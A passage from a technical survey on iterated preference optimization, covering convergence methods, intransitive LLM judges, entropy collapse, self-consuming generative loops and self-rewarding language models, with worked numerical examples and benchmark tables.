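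Stopping a round early can have a similar effect. If training moves the log-probabilities only a tenth of the way from the current model to the exact solution for a fixed reference, an IPO round at β = 10 is identical to one with α = 0.9 and β = 1. Real training doesn't move every log-probability by the same fraction, but this equivalence is a reason to expect less oscillation than the exact map predicts. But when the latest model is the reference, shorter steps only slow the outward spiral.

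**Nash-MD** keeps the small steps but also changes the opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling the result. The next policy improves against this mixture, with a penalty for moving away from it. In the loop's notation, the mixture is both the refreshed reference, with α below 1, and the source of opposing responses. When the policy is a table of probabilities, its latest version approaches the regularized equilibrium with a KL error proportional to 1/T after T rounds, so averaging is unnecessary.

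**IPO-MD** applies this geometric mixture to IPO. Calandriello and colleagues draw both responses from the mixture, giving the reference a weight w, usually 0.125 or 0.25 in their experiments. They prove that at the stable point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game whose penalty is 1/(1 − w) times as large. Applying their sampling rule to exact rounds in the symmetric cycle multiplies the instability threshold by the same factor, so w = 0.25 raises it from 5.77 to about 7.7. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is infeasible for a language model, so they mix the two models' logits one token at a time, which produces a somewhat different distribution. In the summarization test, IPO-MD and online IPO performed about equally well.

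**Proximal methods** solve a series of easier games. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first proves that the latest policy converges under ordinary self-play with policy gradients, but the proof may require a strong KL penalty. It then adds a temporary penalty for moving away from a recent policy, uses self-play to approximately solve the resulting game, and replaces the recent policy with a newer one. With this method, the latest policy converges however weak the original KL penalty is. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses an exponential moving average of the model's weights to stabilize training.

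**Optimistic methods** anticipate the opponent's next move by replacing the latest win rates with twice the latest win rates minus the previous ones, which extrapolates the recent change. In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.3 and α = λ = β = 1, this makes the oscillation shrink by about 1.6% per round instead of growing by about 1.5%. The correction works near the uniform policy as long as βa is below 1, which here means β below about 3.3. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the latest policy converges under optimistic multiplicative weights without any KL penalty. After an initial phase, the error falls by a constant factor per round. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, which a game with plainly bad responses does not have.

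Most of these guarantees assume that the algorithm knows the preference probabilities or can estimate them accurately. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* addresses the case where the algorithm must learn them as it goes, by adding an incentive to explore. The latest policy can converge slowly when a player sees only the payoffs of its own choices. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^−1/4) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of two-player games with this limited feedback, the error after T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). At that rate, reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

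### How often judges are intransitive

Whether developers need these methods depends on how often real judges produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured this in long-form question answering, using sets of three answers where the judge preferred A to B and B to C. GPT-4o then preferred C to A 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time.

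Weaker judges tend to be less consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared the outputs of three models at a time in four scenarios with different gaps in quality. GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive judgments in every scenario, generally more when the models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave more in all four. The study attributes this to the weaker judge's inability to tell outputs apart, which means its biases determine its judgments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found less intransitivity with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B, and the rate depended on how the judge expressed its preferences.

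These rates can overstate the frequency of cycles that matter for training. If a judge is indifferent among three responses and labels each pair once at random, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time, but every entry of P is ½, so nothing drives an oscillation. Position bias can also create cycles. A judge that always picks the first response produces one when it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, but averaging over both orders removes it. Cycles among nearly equal responses also have the smallest margins. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which counts three-way cycles separately for each document, notes that social choice theory has long found cycles to be ubiquitous among nearly equal alternatives.

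A count of cycles misses this difference in margin, so *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* also measured how far the judge's probabilities departed from transitivity. It found two scenarios with the same share of intransitive triples but different departures. Published rates are also hard to compare because *TrustJudge* (2025) includes cases in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C, which need not involve a cycle.

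There is less evidence about cycles in human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites a 2015 study by Klimenko as showing that human preferences can be intransitive, but notes the lack of a curated dataset of such preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) is theoretical and assumes that annotators rank responses at random. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, or 1 in 18. The chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as responses are added, and exceeds 99% with 300 responses. Real annotators agree that some responses are better than others, which makes cycles rarer, especially between good responses and bad ones.

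Developers can also rule out cycles by their choice of judge. If a reward model gives each response a single fixed score and the higher-scoring response is always more likely to win, the preferences are transitive. Many iterated DPO pipelines use such a judge, so a Condorcet cycle cannot explain a decline in their results unless something else changes the preferences between rounds.

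## Consistent preferences and the loss of diversity

When a judge's preferences contain no cycle, every round can push the policy toward the same response. Training may then converge, but to a policy that writes almost nothing else. Entropy measures how far this has gone:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_i \pi_i\log\pi_i$$

It equals log K when the policy spreads its probability evenly over K responses, and zero when a single response has all of it.

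### Two responses

Suppose the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 in 70% of comparisons, β = 10, and both the starting policy and the original reference are split 50/50. Response 1's win rate is 0.2 higher than response 2's against either opponent, so each exact IPO round produces a policy whose log-odds for response 1 are 2 higher than the reference's. With a fixed reference, the log-odds stay at 2, which is a probability of 0.88. With α = 0.5, they approach 4, which is a probability of 0.98. With α = 1, they are 2, 4 and 6 after the first three rounds, and response 1's probability reaches 0.998 after the third.

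DPO adds about 8.5 per round instead of 2, because the Bradley-Terry score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

| Reference-refresh weight α | IPO: response 1 after three rounds | IPO: limit | DPO: response 2 after three rounds | DPO: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 23 million |
| 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 in 110 billion | 0 |

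The policy concentrates because the judge favors one response and a refreshed reference keeps the gains from earlier rounds. Sampling invariance does not prevent this. A Bradley-Terry model always fits the preference between two responses, so the choice of samples cannot change the DPO result. The on-policy share λ has no effect on the IPO numbers either.

### The concentration theorem

Chen and colleagues prove a general result for strongly transitive preferences, under which a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. They also assume that each response does strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one opponent. They prove the result by tracking the log-odds between adjacent responses in the ranking.

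1. Each IPO round sets these log-odds to α times their old value, plus 1 − α times their value in the original reference, plus β times the difference between the two responses' average win rates.
2. Under strong transitivity, that difference is never negative. If λ is below 1, a fixed source that can produce every response supplies some of the opponents in every round. The difference then always exceeds some positive number δ.
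3. At α = 1, the log-odds rise by at least βδ per round without limit. The best response's probability approaches 1, and entropy approaches zero. Entropy can rise at first if the starting policy favors a poor response, but from some round on it only falls.
4. If α is below 1, the effect of each round fades, and the total effect cannot exceed β/(1 − α). The policy never becomes fully deterministic, but it gets as close as one likes when that ratio is large enough.

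For α below 1, Chen and colleagues show that the best response's probability eventually stays above

$$1-\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)-1\right]^{-1}$$

They conclude that concentration grows with βλ/(1 − α). The λ appears because the proof multiplies the win-rate difference by λ, even though the sampling mixture already accounts for λ. Without the extra factor, the bound is stronger and depends on β/(1 − α). The bound is loose in any case. In the two-response example with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, it guarantees 91%, while the true limit is about two parts in a billion below 100%. The bound also omits the reference's log-odds, so it is guaranteed to hold only if the reference does not favor worse responses over better ones.

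An exact formula for the stable policy is more informative:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}}+\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\sum_k\mu_k\,(P_{ik}-P_{jk})$$

The first term is the reference's own preference, which keeps its full weight in every round. A more varied reference can therefore preserve some variety, but only if the second term is not much larger than the first. λ enters only through μ, the mix of opponents.

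For DPO, Chen and colleagues use the same argument with fitted scores instead of average win rates. Score gaps are at least four times the win-rate differences, so their bound depends on 4βδ/(1 − α), with no extra λ, and on the reference's log-odds. If the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model with scores r, the limit is exactly the reference reweighted by exp(βr/(1 − α)), for any λ.

The proof does not cover λ = 1, where the model writes every response. If response 1 beats response 2 outright, entropy still falls to zero at α = 1, because response 1 keeps its advantage over every other response. A tie between the two best responses can prevent this. Suppose responses 1 and 2 tie, response 1 beats response 3 in 88% of comparisons, and response 2 beats it in 73%. With β = 10 and α = 1, IPO from a uniform start nearly eliminates response 3 within a few rounds. Because the remaining two responses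 tie, the policy then settles at about 63% and 37%. Training only on the model's own samples preserves more variety in this example than adding even a small share from a fixed uniform source, which would keep response 3 in the comparisons and eventually concentrate the policy on response 1.

### Entropy on the HelpSteer matrices

In the HelpSteer simulations described earlier, Chen and colleagues also recorded the final entropy for the strongly transitive matrices. Under IPO, raising either α or β eventually drove the average entropy close to zero. Under DPO, β had the largest effect and α had a smaller one. Raising λ slightly increased the final entropy under both methods, contrary to what the βλ/(1 − α) rule suggests. Ties may explain this, since the win probabilities come from whole-number ratings and many responses have equal scores.

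Near the settings where collapse began, the final entropy varied widely between matrices, so a β that preserves variety on one prompt may eliminate it on another.

In a separate DPO test on a single matrix, λ made little difference. That matrix fits a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, so in theory λ should make no difference.

### When concentration is a problem

If the favored response really is the best one, the objective is supposed to concentrate probability on it. At α = 0, the 88% in the two-response example is the optimal balance between winning comparisons and staying near the reference. A moving reference changes that balance, so at α = 1 a developer who chose β = 10 to limit how far the policy moves gets the β = 30 policy after three rounds.

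The lost variety matters little if the 30% of judgments that favored response 2 were mistakes. But if they came from people who wanted a different kind of answer, a model that writes response 1 99.8% of the time rarely serves them. One DPO round at β = 1 would instead produce the two responses in a 70/30 ratio, matching the judgments.

Concentration also makes the next batch less informative, because comparing a response with itself provides no training signal. In the example, two independent samples differ 50% of the time at the start, 21% of the time when response 1 has a probability of 0.88, and 0.5% of the time when it has a probability of 0.998.

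Reasoning tasks can run short of useful preference pairs for a related reason. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports that iterated DPO tends to level off after several rounds. As the model improves, more of the training problems become too easy, while on the hardest ones it still produces no correct answer to pair with the wrong ones. When the researchers split a mathematics dataset into five parts and used a new part each round, performance kept improving. They also suspect that the quality of their automatically generated test cases stops improving, which new problems would not fix.

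Third, errors become harder to correct. If developers estimated the 70% preference from five comparisons, response 2 would win the majority about 16% of the time. With α = 1, a loop that kept using that wrong estimate would concentrate on the worse response. New labels could correct the mistake, but only while the model still wrote both responses often enough for the judge to compare them.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that the verifier's accuracy can affect whether diversity is lost. It repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, after a fixed verifier had filtered the answers. It measured useful variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k did not decline over the rounds when the verifier used the true answers, but it did when the verifier was a 72-billion-parameter model, because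 on some questions the trained model concentrated on wrong answers that the verifier had accepted. Pass@k does not measure variety in wording or method among correct answers, so that variety may have declined even with the true answers.

### Diversity loss in trained models

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) measured the diversity of the text directly, comparing repeated supervised fine-tuning with iterated DPO on reasoning problems. Under both methods, correct and incorrect answers became less diverse in wording, meaning and logic over the rounds. Iterated DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did. Since fine-tuning uses no pairwise comparisons, the DPO loss cannot be the only cause of the decline.

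*DIVE* (2025) compared ordinary iterative self-improvement with a version designed to keep the outputs varied. The modified version's outputs were more diverse on six measures in every round, and the difference grew with the number of rounds.

Diversity also falls in reinforcement learning that doesn't use a changing preference dataset. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the policy's entropy dropped quickly under GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. GRPO and two other methods also reduced the variety of word sequences in the answers. Adding a term that rewards exploration kept entropy much higher.

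These results are consistent with the concentration theorem but do not test it. The studies did not isolate the effect of α or β, and a model that adopts one answer format would also score lower on many diversity measures.

### Training on outputs that people select

A similar loop can arise without deliberate preference training. People generate several images and publish the one they like, and developers later train on the published images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process. A model generates K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next model learns to imitate the selected outputs, and the rejected ones are left out of its training data.

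With very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. This is the same as an exact DPO round at β = 1 and α = 1 with Bradley-Terry scores r, so selection alone can reproduce the effect of preference optimization. With K = 2, response 1's probability in the two-response example rises more slowly, from 50% to 60%, 70% and 78% over three rounds. But once response 2 is rare, each round still cuts its probability by about 40%.

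Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. Improvement can stop only when the variance is zero, so in the limit every output has the highest reward. If the starting model gives positive probability to the best outputs, the limit is its original distribution restricted to them. Variety therefore survives among equally good outputs but disappears everywhere else.

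The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became increasingly uneven, even though this reward did not target a particular class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

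Mixing real data into each training set can stop this loss of diversity. Let c be the share of selected outputs in each training set, with the rest drawn from a fixed source. Selection multiplies any output's probability by at most K. If no output is more than M times as probable as in the fixed source in one round, the limit for the next round is (1 − c) + cKM. When c is below 1/K, this limit converges to (1 − c)/(1 − cK), whose logarithm bounds the KL divergence from the source. With four candidates per prompt, the guarantee requires c below 25%. The average of exp(r) still remains above its starting value. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, a mixture with one-third selected images kept the classes roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

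Fixed data affect a model differently when it imitates them than when they are used in preference optimization. If half the data a model imitates come from a source that gives responses 1 and 2 equally often, the model must give response 2 a probability of at least 25%. With K = 2, the example settles at about 60% for response 1. In IPO or DPO, the fixed source only supplies responses for the judge to compare, and the judge still prefers response 1, so adding them leaves the 88% unchanged.

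Real data protect less well against adversarial selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that mixing in real images moved the model closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not prevent the damage from adversarial curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change with the model's outputs, so preferences can drift as diversity falls. It proposes choosing both the fixed dataset and its share of the training data to steer the loop toward a desired equilibrium.

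### Models that train on one another's outputs

Models also learn from other models' outputs, as Olmo 3 does from Qwen's. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on real data, generated data and outputs selected by people. They prove that both models converge if the share of real data is large enough, under assumptions similar to those of performative prediction. A related condition guarantees convergence for any order of updates, based on each model's ρ, the contraction factor from that theory. If the two models have equal ρ, then ρ must be below 1/4, compared with 1 for a single model.

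More selection by people increases the average reward when there is a single model, but can reduce it when there are two. One reason is that users of the two models may want different things, so a model learns from outputs selected to suit the other model's users. But more selection can reduce the average reward even when it pushes a model in a direction that improves that model's own score.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. The text model copies the image model's numbers and adds h·(1, −1), where h is the amount of selected text. The image model then multiplies the text model's numbers by a matrix W. The text model's score is its first number, so selection directly raises the score by h. At the stable point, however, the score falls by 0.5h.

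Retraining would not actually reach that point. One eigenvalue of their W is about −1.64, so deviations from the stable point grow. But the reversal does not depend on this instability. Consider instead

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.36\\0.36&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0, so retraining converges. The initial push of (1, −1) returns from the image model as (−0.18, −0.36), because the drop in the second number also lowers the first. Each later return is 0.9 times the previous one. Together, the returns lower the score by 1.8h, more than the direct gain of h, so more selection leaves the text model with a lower score.

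In simulations with 24 parameters per model, Zhang and colleagues found that increasing selection for one model raised the other's score when coupling was weak and lowered it when coupling was strong. They also trained pairs of image models with opposing color preferences and pairs of small language models that summarized or paraphrased text. More selection did not always improve alignment in these experiments.

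Models can also become more alike without any selection. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent models as a network in which links show whose outputs each model trains on. They measure diversity as the variance between the models' average outputs, which says nothing about how varied any one model's outputs are. If links are symmetric and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, this variance is at most

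$$\frac{1}{(1+s\mu_2)^2}$$

times the variance between the models' real datasets. Here s is the ratio of generated to real data, and μ_2 measures how well connected the network is. For two models that each train on half real data and half outputs from the other, s = 1 and μ_2 = 2. The difference between their average outputs shrinks to a third of the difference between their real datasets.

Wei and colleagues then trained four image models on different subsets of CIFAR-10. Stronger links between the models and more generated data generally made them more alike. Models trained in isolation, however, stayed different, which Wei and colleagues attribute to unstable training rather than useful variety.

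## Models that judge their own responses

In a self-rewarding loop, the current model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them, and DPO trains it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. Both the responses and their labels depend on the model, so the preference matrix P changes from round to round. DPO's invariance to sampling under Bradley-Terry preferences no longer ensures that the loop is stable, because the scores behind those preferences change with the policy.

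### Two kinds of internal judge

A prompted judge is the model itself, asked to judge a response using a scoring rubric. The other kind of judge, the implicit reward, needs no judging prompt. It is the quantity θ from the one-round analysis, which measures how much training has raised a response's probability relative to the reference model. Developers can compute it even for responses that no judge has scored.

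A model's prompted verdicts and its implicit rewards can disagree often, even though both come from the same weights. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on its own prompted verdicts and compared the two judges on newly generated pairs. They disagreed on 49.5% of pairs after the first round and 52.5% after the third, about the rate expected by chance. On each pair where they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least about 50%.

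### The original experiment

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the loop in which a model is prompted to judge its own responses in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The resulting model, M1, wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times on a five-point rubric. The response with the highest average score won. One DPO round on 3,964 pairs from M1 produced M2, and another on 6,942 pairs from M2 produced M3. The three reported iterations therefore include only two rounds of self-judged training.

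| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The judge improved even though the DPO data contained no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following instructions to judge. However, they tested the judge on human-written responses, so the improvement may not extend to comparing the quality of the model's own responses, which the loop requires.

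The growth in length makes the win rates harder to interpret, since language-model judges tend to favor longer responses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model wrote each one. In that comparison, the later models did better against a supervised baseline. The training did not improve performance on mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor mathematical performance as a general weakness of earlier self-rewarding methods and has the model judge solutions step by step instead.

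The experiment also used two outside models. A fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 updates to decide when to stop a round. Claude 2 supplied no training labels, but its comparisons could end a round before the self-generated labels made the model much worse.

### What one exact round does

When the judge's scores r define Bradley-Terry preferences, an exact round of DPO reweights the reference policy by exp(βr). If r comes from the model's own probabilities, the result depends on how the judge computes r and which model is the reference.

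| Judge's score | Reference for the update | Next policy is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the current model | Current model | π_t^(1+β) |
| Implicit reward relative to the initial model | Initial model | π_t |
| Implicit reward relative to the initial model | Current model | π_t² / π_0 |
| Implicit reward relative to the previous model | Current model | π_t² / π_(t−1) |

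In the second row, every policy is stable because the labels only repeat preferences already present in the model's probabilities. Similarly, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a model's implicit reward is distilled back into the same model, leaving the model unchanged gives a loss of zero.

In practice, training loops with this judge do change the model, partly because they use hard labels. If one response has an implicit reward 0.02 higher than another's, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers it 50.5% of the time, but a hard label treats the preference as certain, so DPO has no finite optimal margin. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the harm in self-rewarding training to this overconfident labeling, since many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality.

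They also offer a convergence theorem. Each round first picks the labels that minimize the loss for the current model, then picks the model that minimizes the loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, so it must converge. The argument works for a fixed set of responses, but the next round evaluates the loss on responses from the new model, and this change of data can raise the loss. The proof leaves out this effect, which is the subject of performative prediction. Even on fixed responses, a converging loss would not show that the labels were right.

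The last row of the table is a simplified version of DICE, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. DICE starts from a model that has already had one DPO round on outside preference data, and scores new responses by how much the latest round raised their log-probabilities. In the exact version, each round changes the log-probabilities by the same amount as the round before. With β unchanged, two further rounds therefore triple the first round's change, including any mistakes it learned.

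### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze the first row, where a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Each round uses n pairs sampled from that model, which also serves as the reference. Their central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

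where y*_t(x) is the model's most probable response to prompt x. The condition number is 1 when the model always gives the same response to a prompt, and it grows as probability spreads out. If the most probable response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, κ is about 38,000.

The first theorem concerns a single round. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own most probable response a probability of at most 1/2. In the hardest cases, up to logarithmic factors, the share of failures after one round is at least of order

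$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. A model with a diffuse starting distribution may therefore need a very large batch. The theorem proves that such hard cases exist, not that every diffuse model is one.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, is certain to find a response whose probability is above the threshold of 1/2. Otherwise, it can miss even the most probable response. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A leads to two different responses, at 30% each, while B leads to only one, at 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the more probable response that starts with B.

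For T rounds, Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound. With high probability, and again up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of at most 1 − δ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\left(1+\sqrt{cn}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The second term in the brackets, which contains the initial condition number, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because q is below 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, since early rounds make the model consistent with itself and later rounds are limited only by sample size.

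The bound holds under three assumptions. The class of policies must contain the exact solution of each round. The minimum confidence c, the lowest probability the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round, must be above zero. The margin γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up on any prompt in any round, must also be above zero.

The definition of c weakens the result considerably because it includes round 0. The initial model must give every top response a probability of at least c, so κ_0 is at most 1/c. The decaying term therefore never exceeds the constant term, and removing the decaying term can at most halve the bound. The constant term also still depends on the initial model, because one prompt with a very low starting confidence makes c small. If the top response to some prompt starts with a probability of one in a million,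 1/√c is at least 1,000 however many rounds follow.

Fu and colleagues also use β inconsistently. It is an inverse temperature in their stated objective but a penalty weight in their loss. The two versions agree at β = 1. Their theorem requires β to be at most of order 1/√n, and a larger β adds error in the proof, which fits a penalty weight. Under that reading, with 10,000 pairs and β = 0.01, an exact round would raise every probability to the 101st power. The theorem would then describe rounds that each move the policy almost all the way to its most probable response.

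### Consistent and still wrong

The guarantee concerns how much probability the model gives its most likely response, not whether that response is correct. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. At β = 1, the update rule of Fu and colleagues squares each probability and rescales. One update therefore changes the probabilities to about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which makes the correct response less likely.

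| Round | First response | Second response (correct) | Third response | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

The condition number approaches its ideal value of 1 while the chance of a correct response falls from 30% to 2%. If the first two probabilities were swapped at the start, each round would have the same condition number as before, but the model would end up almost always correct. The initial model's confidence stops mattering over the rounds, but its ranking of the responses persists.

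Each round multiplies every difference in log-probability by 1 + β, so the map expands differences between policies, and two that start close together can end up far apart. If three responses start with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the first reaches 0.96 after seven rounds at β = 1. Training with an outside judge whose scores are fixed also concentrates the policy if the reference is updated to the current model each round, but each round then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between two responses.

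Anchoring the reference can stop this growth. With a refresh weight α and log-probability rewards, the centered log-probabilities x follow

$$x_{t+1}=(\alpha+\beta)\,x_t+(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{ref}}$$

so the loop converges from every start exactly when α + β is below 1. With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, the example settles with the first response at 66%. At β = 10, no reference between the initial and the latest model is enough. The on-policy share does not appear in the condition, because one policy fits the scores exactly on every pair.

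Sharpening a policy in this way can still raise its average score. Suppose the starting probabilities are the same on every prompt, but the first response is correct on two thirds of prompts and the second on the rest. Over three rounds, the chance that a sampled response is correct rises from 43% to 66%, but the model nearly stops producing correct responses to the prompts where the second response is correct. Sharpening can also improve greedy decoding. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of the response that starts with B from 40% to 61%, so greedy decoding then produces it.

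Fu and colleagues say the results of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with their theory, since exponential decay would produce large early gains followed by a plateau. But the two self-judged rounds in that experiment raised the win rate by 5.4 and 5.1 points, with little sign of a plateau. A log-probability reward also tends to favor short responses, because each additional token can only lower a response's log-probability. Responses in the experiment more than doubled in length, so the prompted judge must have been rewarding something else. The judge may also have used information that the writer's probabilities did not reflect, in which case self-judging could correct a ranking instead of only sharpening it.

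### Measured declines

Longer runs have produced both gains and declines. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports one of the more favorable results, from four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and includes a self-rewarding baseline with a length correction. The table counts only self-judged rounds. "Win rate" means the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "average" means average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

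| Run | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*: baseline with prompted judge, win rate | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 | |
| Zhou and colleagues: Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted judge, win rate | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 | | |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues: Llama-3, prompted judge, win rate | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 | | |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues: Llama-3, DICE, win rate | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 | | |
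| Chen, Liu and colleagues: Zephyr, DICE, win rate | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | | |
| Wang and colleagues: Llama-3, implicit reward, average | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |

The last run had the largest fall, and the decline accelerated. On GSM8K alone, accuracy fell from 78.39% to 78.01% after the first round, 77.48% after the second and 59.29% after the fifth. The average for Llama-2 7B declined sooner, from 49.35% to 48.00% and then 40.08%.

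In the same study, using a prompted judge lowered Llama-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 86.40% to 80.40% in the first round and to 80.20% in the second. But its GSM8K score rose slightly over the same two rounds, from 78.39% to 78.99%.

Some of these declines are easy to miss in scores that aren't corrected for response length. In the Mistral-7B-Instruct run, the raw win rate rose every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while average response length grew from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-corrected win rate fell from the second round on.

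Wang and colleagues replaced the internal judge with an outside reward model with access to the benchmarks' answer labels. Llama-2's average then rose to 59.35% after two rounds, 19 points above the self-judged model. Poor labels from the internal judge therefore account for much of Llama-2's decline under self-judging. They do not explain every decline, since Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy still fell from 80.82% to 76.04% between the first and second rounds with the outside judge.

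Repeated training can also make a model worse when it doesn't judge its own responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for two more rounds on a fixed set of outside comparisons. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69% to 13.40% after the first round, then fell to 4.96% after the second. They suggest stale data and overfitting as causes.

The DICE paper offers a different hypothesis for the drop in its third round. DICE reused the same prompts in every round, whereas other studies used new ones, and the paper suggests, without testing it, that varying the prompts might help. New prompts are not sufficient, because plain self-rewarding declined both when Wang and colleagues divided their prompts among the rounds and when Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample for each round.

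### Correcting for length and training the judge

The simplest repairs correct for a known bias, such as a preference for longer responses. DICE subtracts a penalty proportional to length from each implicit reward, set so that winners and losers have nearly the same average length. Before the correction, winners in the first batch were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. In a Zephyr run on self-generated data alone, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 18.88% with the correction and 13.32% without it. Doubling the penalty cut the average response to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.40%.

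DICE also mixes outside preference data into each batch. The best mixture contained half outside data for Zephyr but only a tenth for Llama-3. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher quality of Llama-3's own data. Both runs in the table include the length penalty and the outside data, so neither measure prevented the third-round drop.

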